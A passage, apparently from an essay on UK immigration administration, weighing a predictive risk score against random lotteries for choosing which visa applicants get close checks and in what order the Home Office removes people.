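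The heavier burden would fall on applicants. To match the stronger score, a lottery would closely check about 55,700 people who would have gone home on time, compared with about 17,700 under the score. Some of them would miss weddings too. Complex visitor applications in Britain already wait far longer than simple ones, so lengthening the slow queue would hurt many people unless the ministry hired more staff. Under a lottery, applicants from Toronto would be as likely to face a close check as applicants from Accra. That may be fairer, and complaints from Toronto might persuade a ministry to shorten the checks.

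Lotteries suit visas and benefits better than removals. If the Home Office drew names at random from the people it could lawfully remove, Joseph might be removed before a man with a recent conviction for violence. Few people would want that. The Home Office could instead start with people who have convictions and then take the oldest cases first. This would need no prediction, and a caseworker could explain the order to Joseph in a sentence.
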